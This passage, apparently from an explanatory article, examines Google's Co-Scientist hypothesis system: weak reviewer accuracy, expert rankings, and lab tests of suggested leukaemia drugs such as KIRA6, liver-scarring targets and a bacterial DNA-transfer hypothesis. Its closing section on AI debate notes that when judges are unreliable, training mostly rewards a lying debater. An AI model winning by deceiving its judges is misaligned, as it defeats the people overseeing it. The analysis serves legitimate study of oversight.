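A test closer to research used hypotheses from papers published after Gemini's training data ended. The reviewing agents were poor at telling the system's correct ideas from its incorrect ones. Given one of each, they would score the correct idea higher about 52% of the time, or 60% with feedback from earlier debates, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are for the reviewers' scores, not the Elo ratings, but the agents use the reviews to decide which ideas to discard and how to improve the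 rest.

Experts ranked proposals from Co-Scientist and three other AI systems on 11 problems. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, but at 2.36 it was only slightly better than the 2.5 that each system would average if all four were equally good.

### What the laboratory found

For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked suggestions. Three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose disease was advanced. The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this cancer, even in the laboratory, and experts again picked three. Only one, KIRA6, had much effect. The table shows the concentration needed to halve the cells' growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect:

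| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |
| TK6, not leukaemia | 180 |

KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against the leukaemia line KG-1a as against the comparison cells, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the comparison cells were. A doctor would therefore need to know which patients have cells like KG-1a. In two of the seven drug combinations, the drugs worked better together than separately in both cell lines tested.

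In a study of liver scarring, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown lumps of human liver tissue. In a third project, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. They had already found, but not published, that the pieces use the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts. Within two days, Co-Scientist produced the same hypothesis and ranked it first. This is the strongest support for the ranking, though it is a single case, and the researchers knew which question was worth asking.

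The other successes provide less evidence about the tournament. Experts chose the single drugs and the liver targets from highly ranked suggestions, and the paper reports no matching tests of low-ranked ones. The results show that the whole process, including the experts, can produce hypotheses that survive a first test, but not how much the Elo ratings contributed.

### What debate needs from outside

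A debate can shrink the judge's task but can't remove it. When the debate is about a mathematical proof, it may end on a single inference that a person can check without understanding the rest. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote when one judge isn't reliable enough. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and training will mostly reward the liar. In practice judges often share errors, as those in Zhou's panel did.

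Other questions, like the bias of Schaul's untossed coin, depend on a fact that argument can't establish. KIRA6, nanvuranlat and leflunomide all came from the same ranking and passed the experts' review, but tests on living cells were needed to show that only KIRA6 had much effect.
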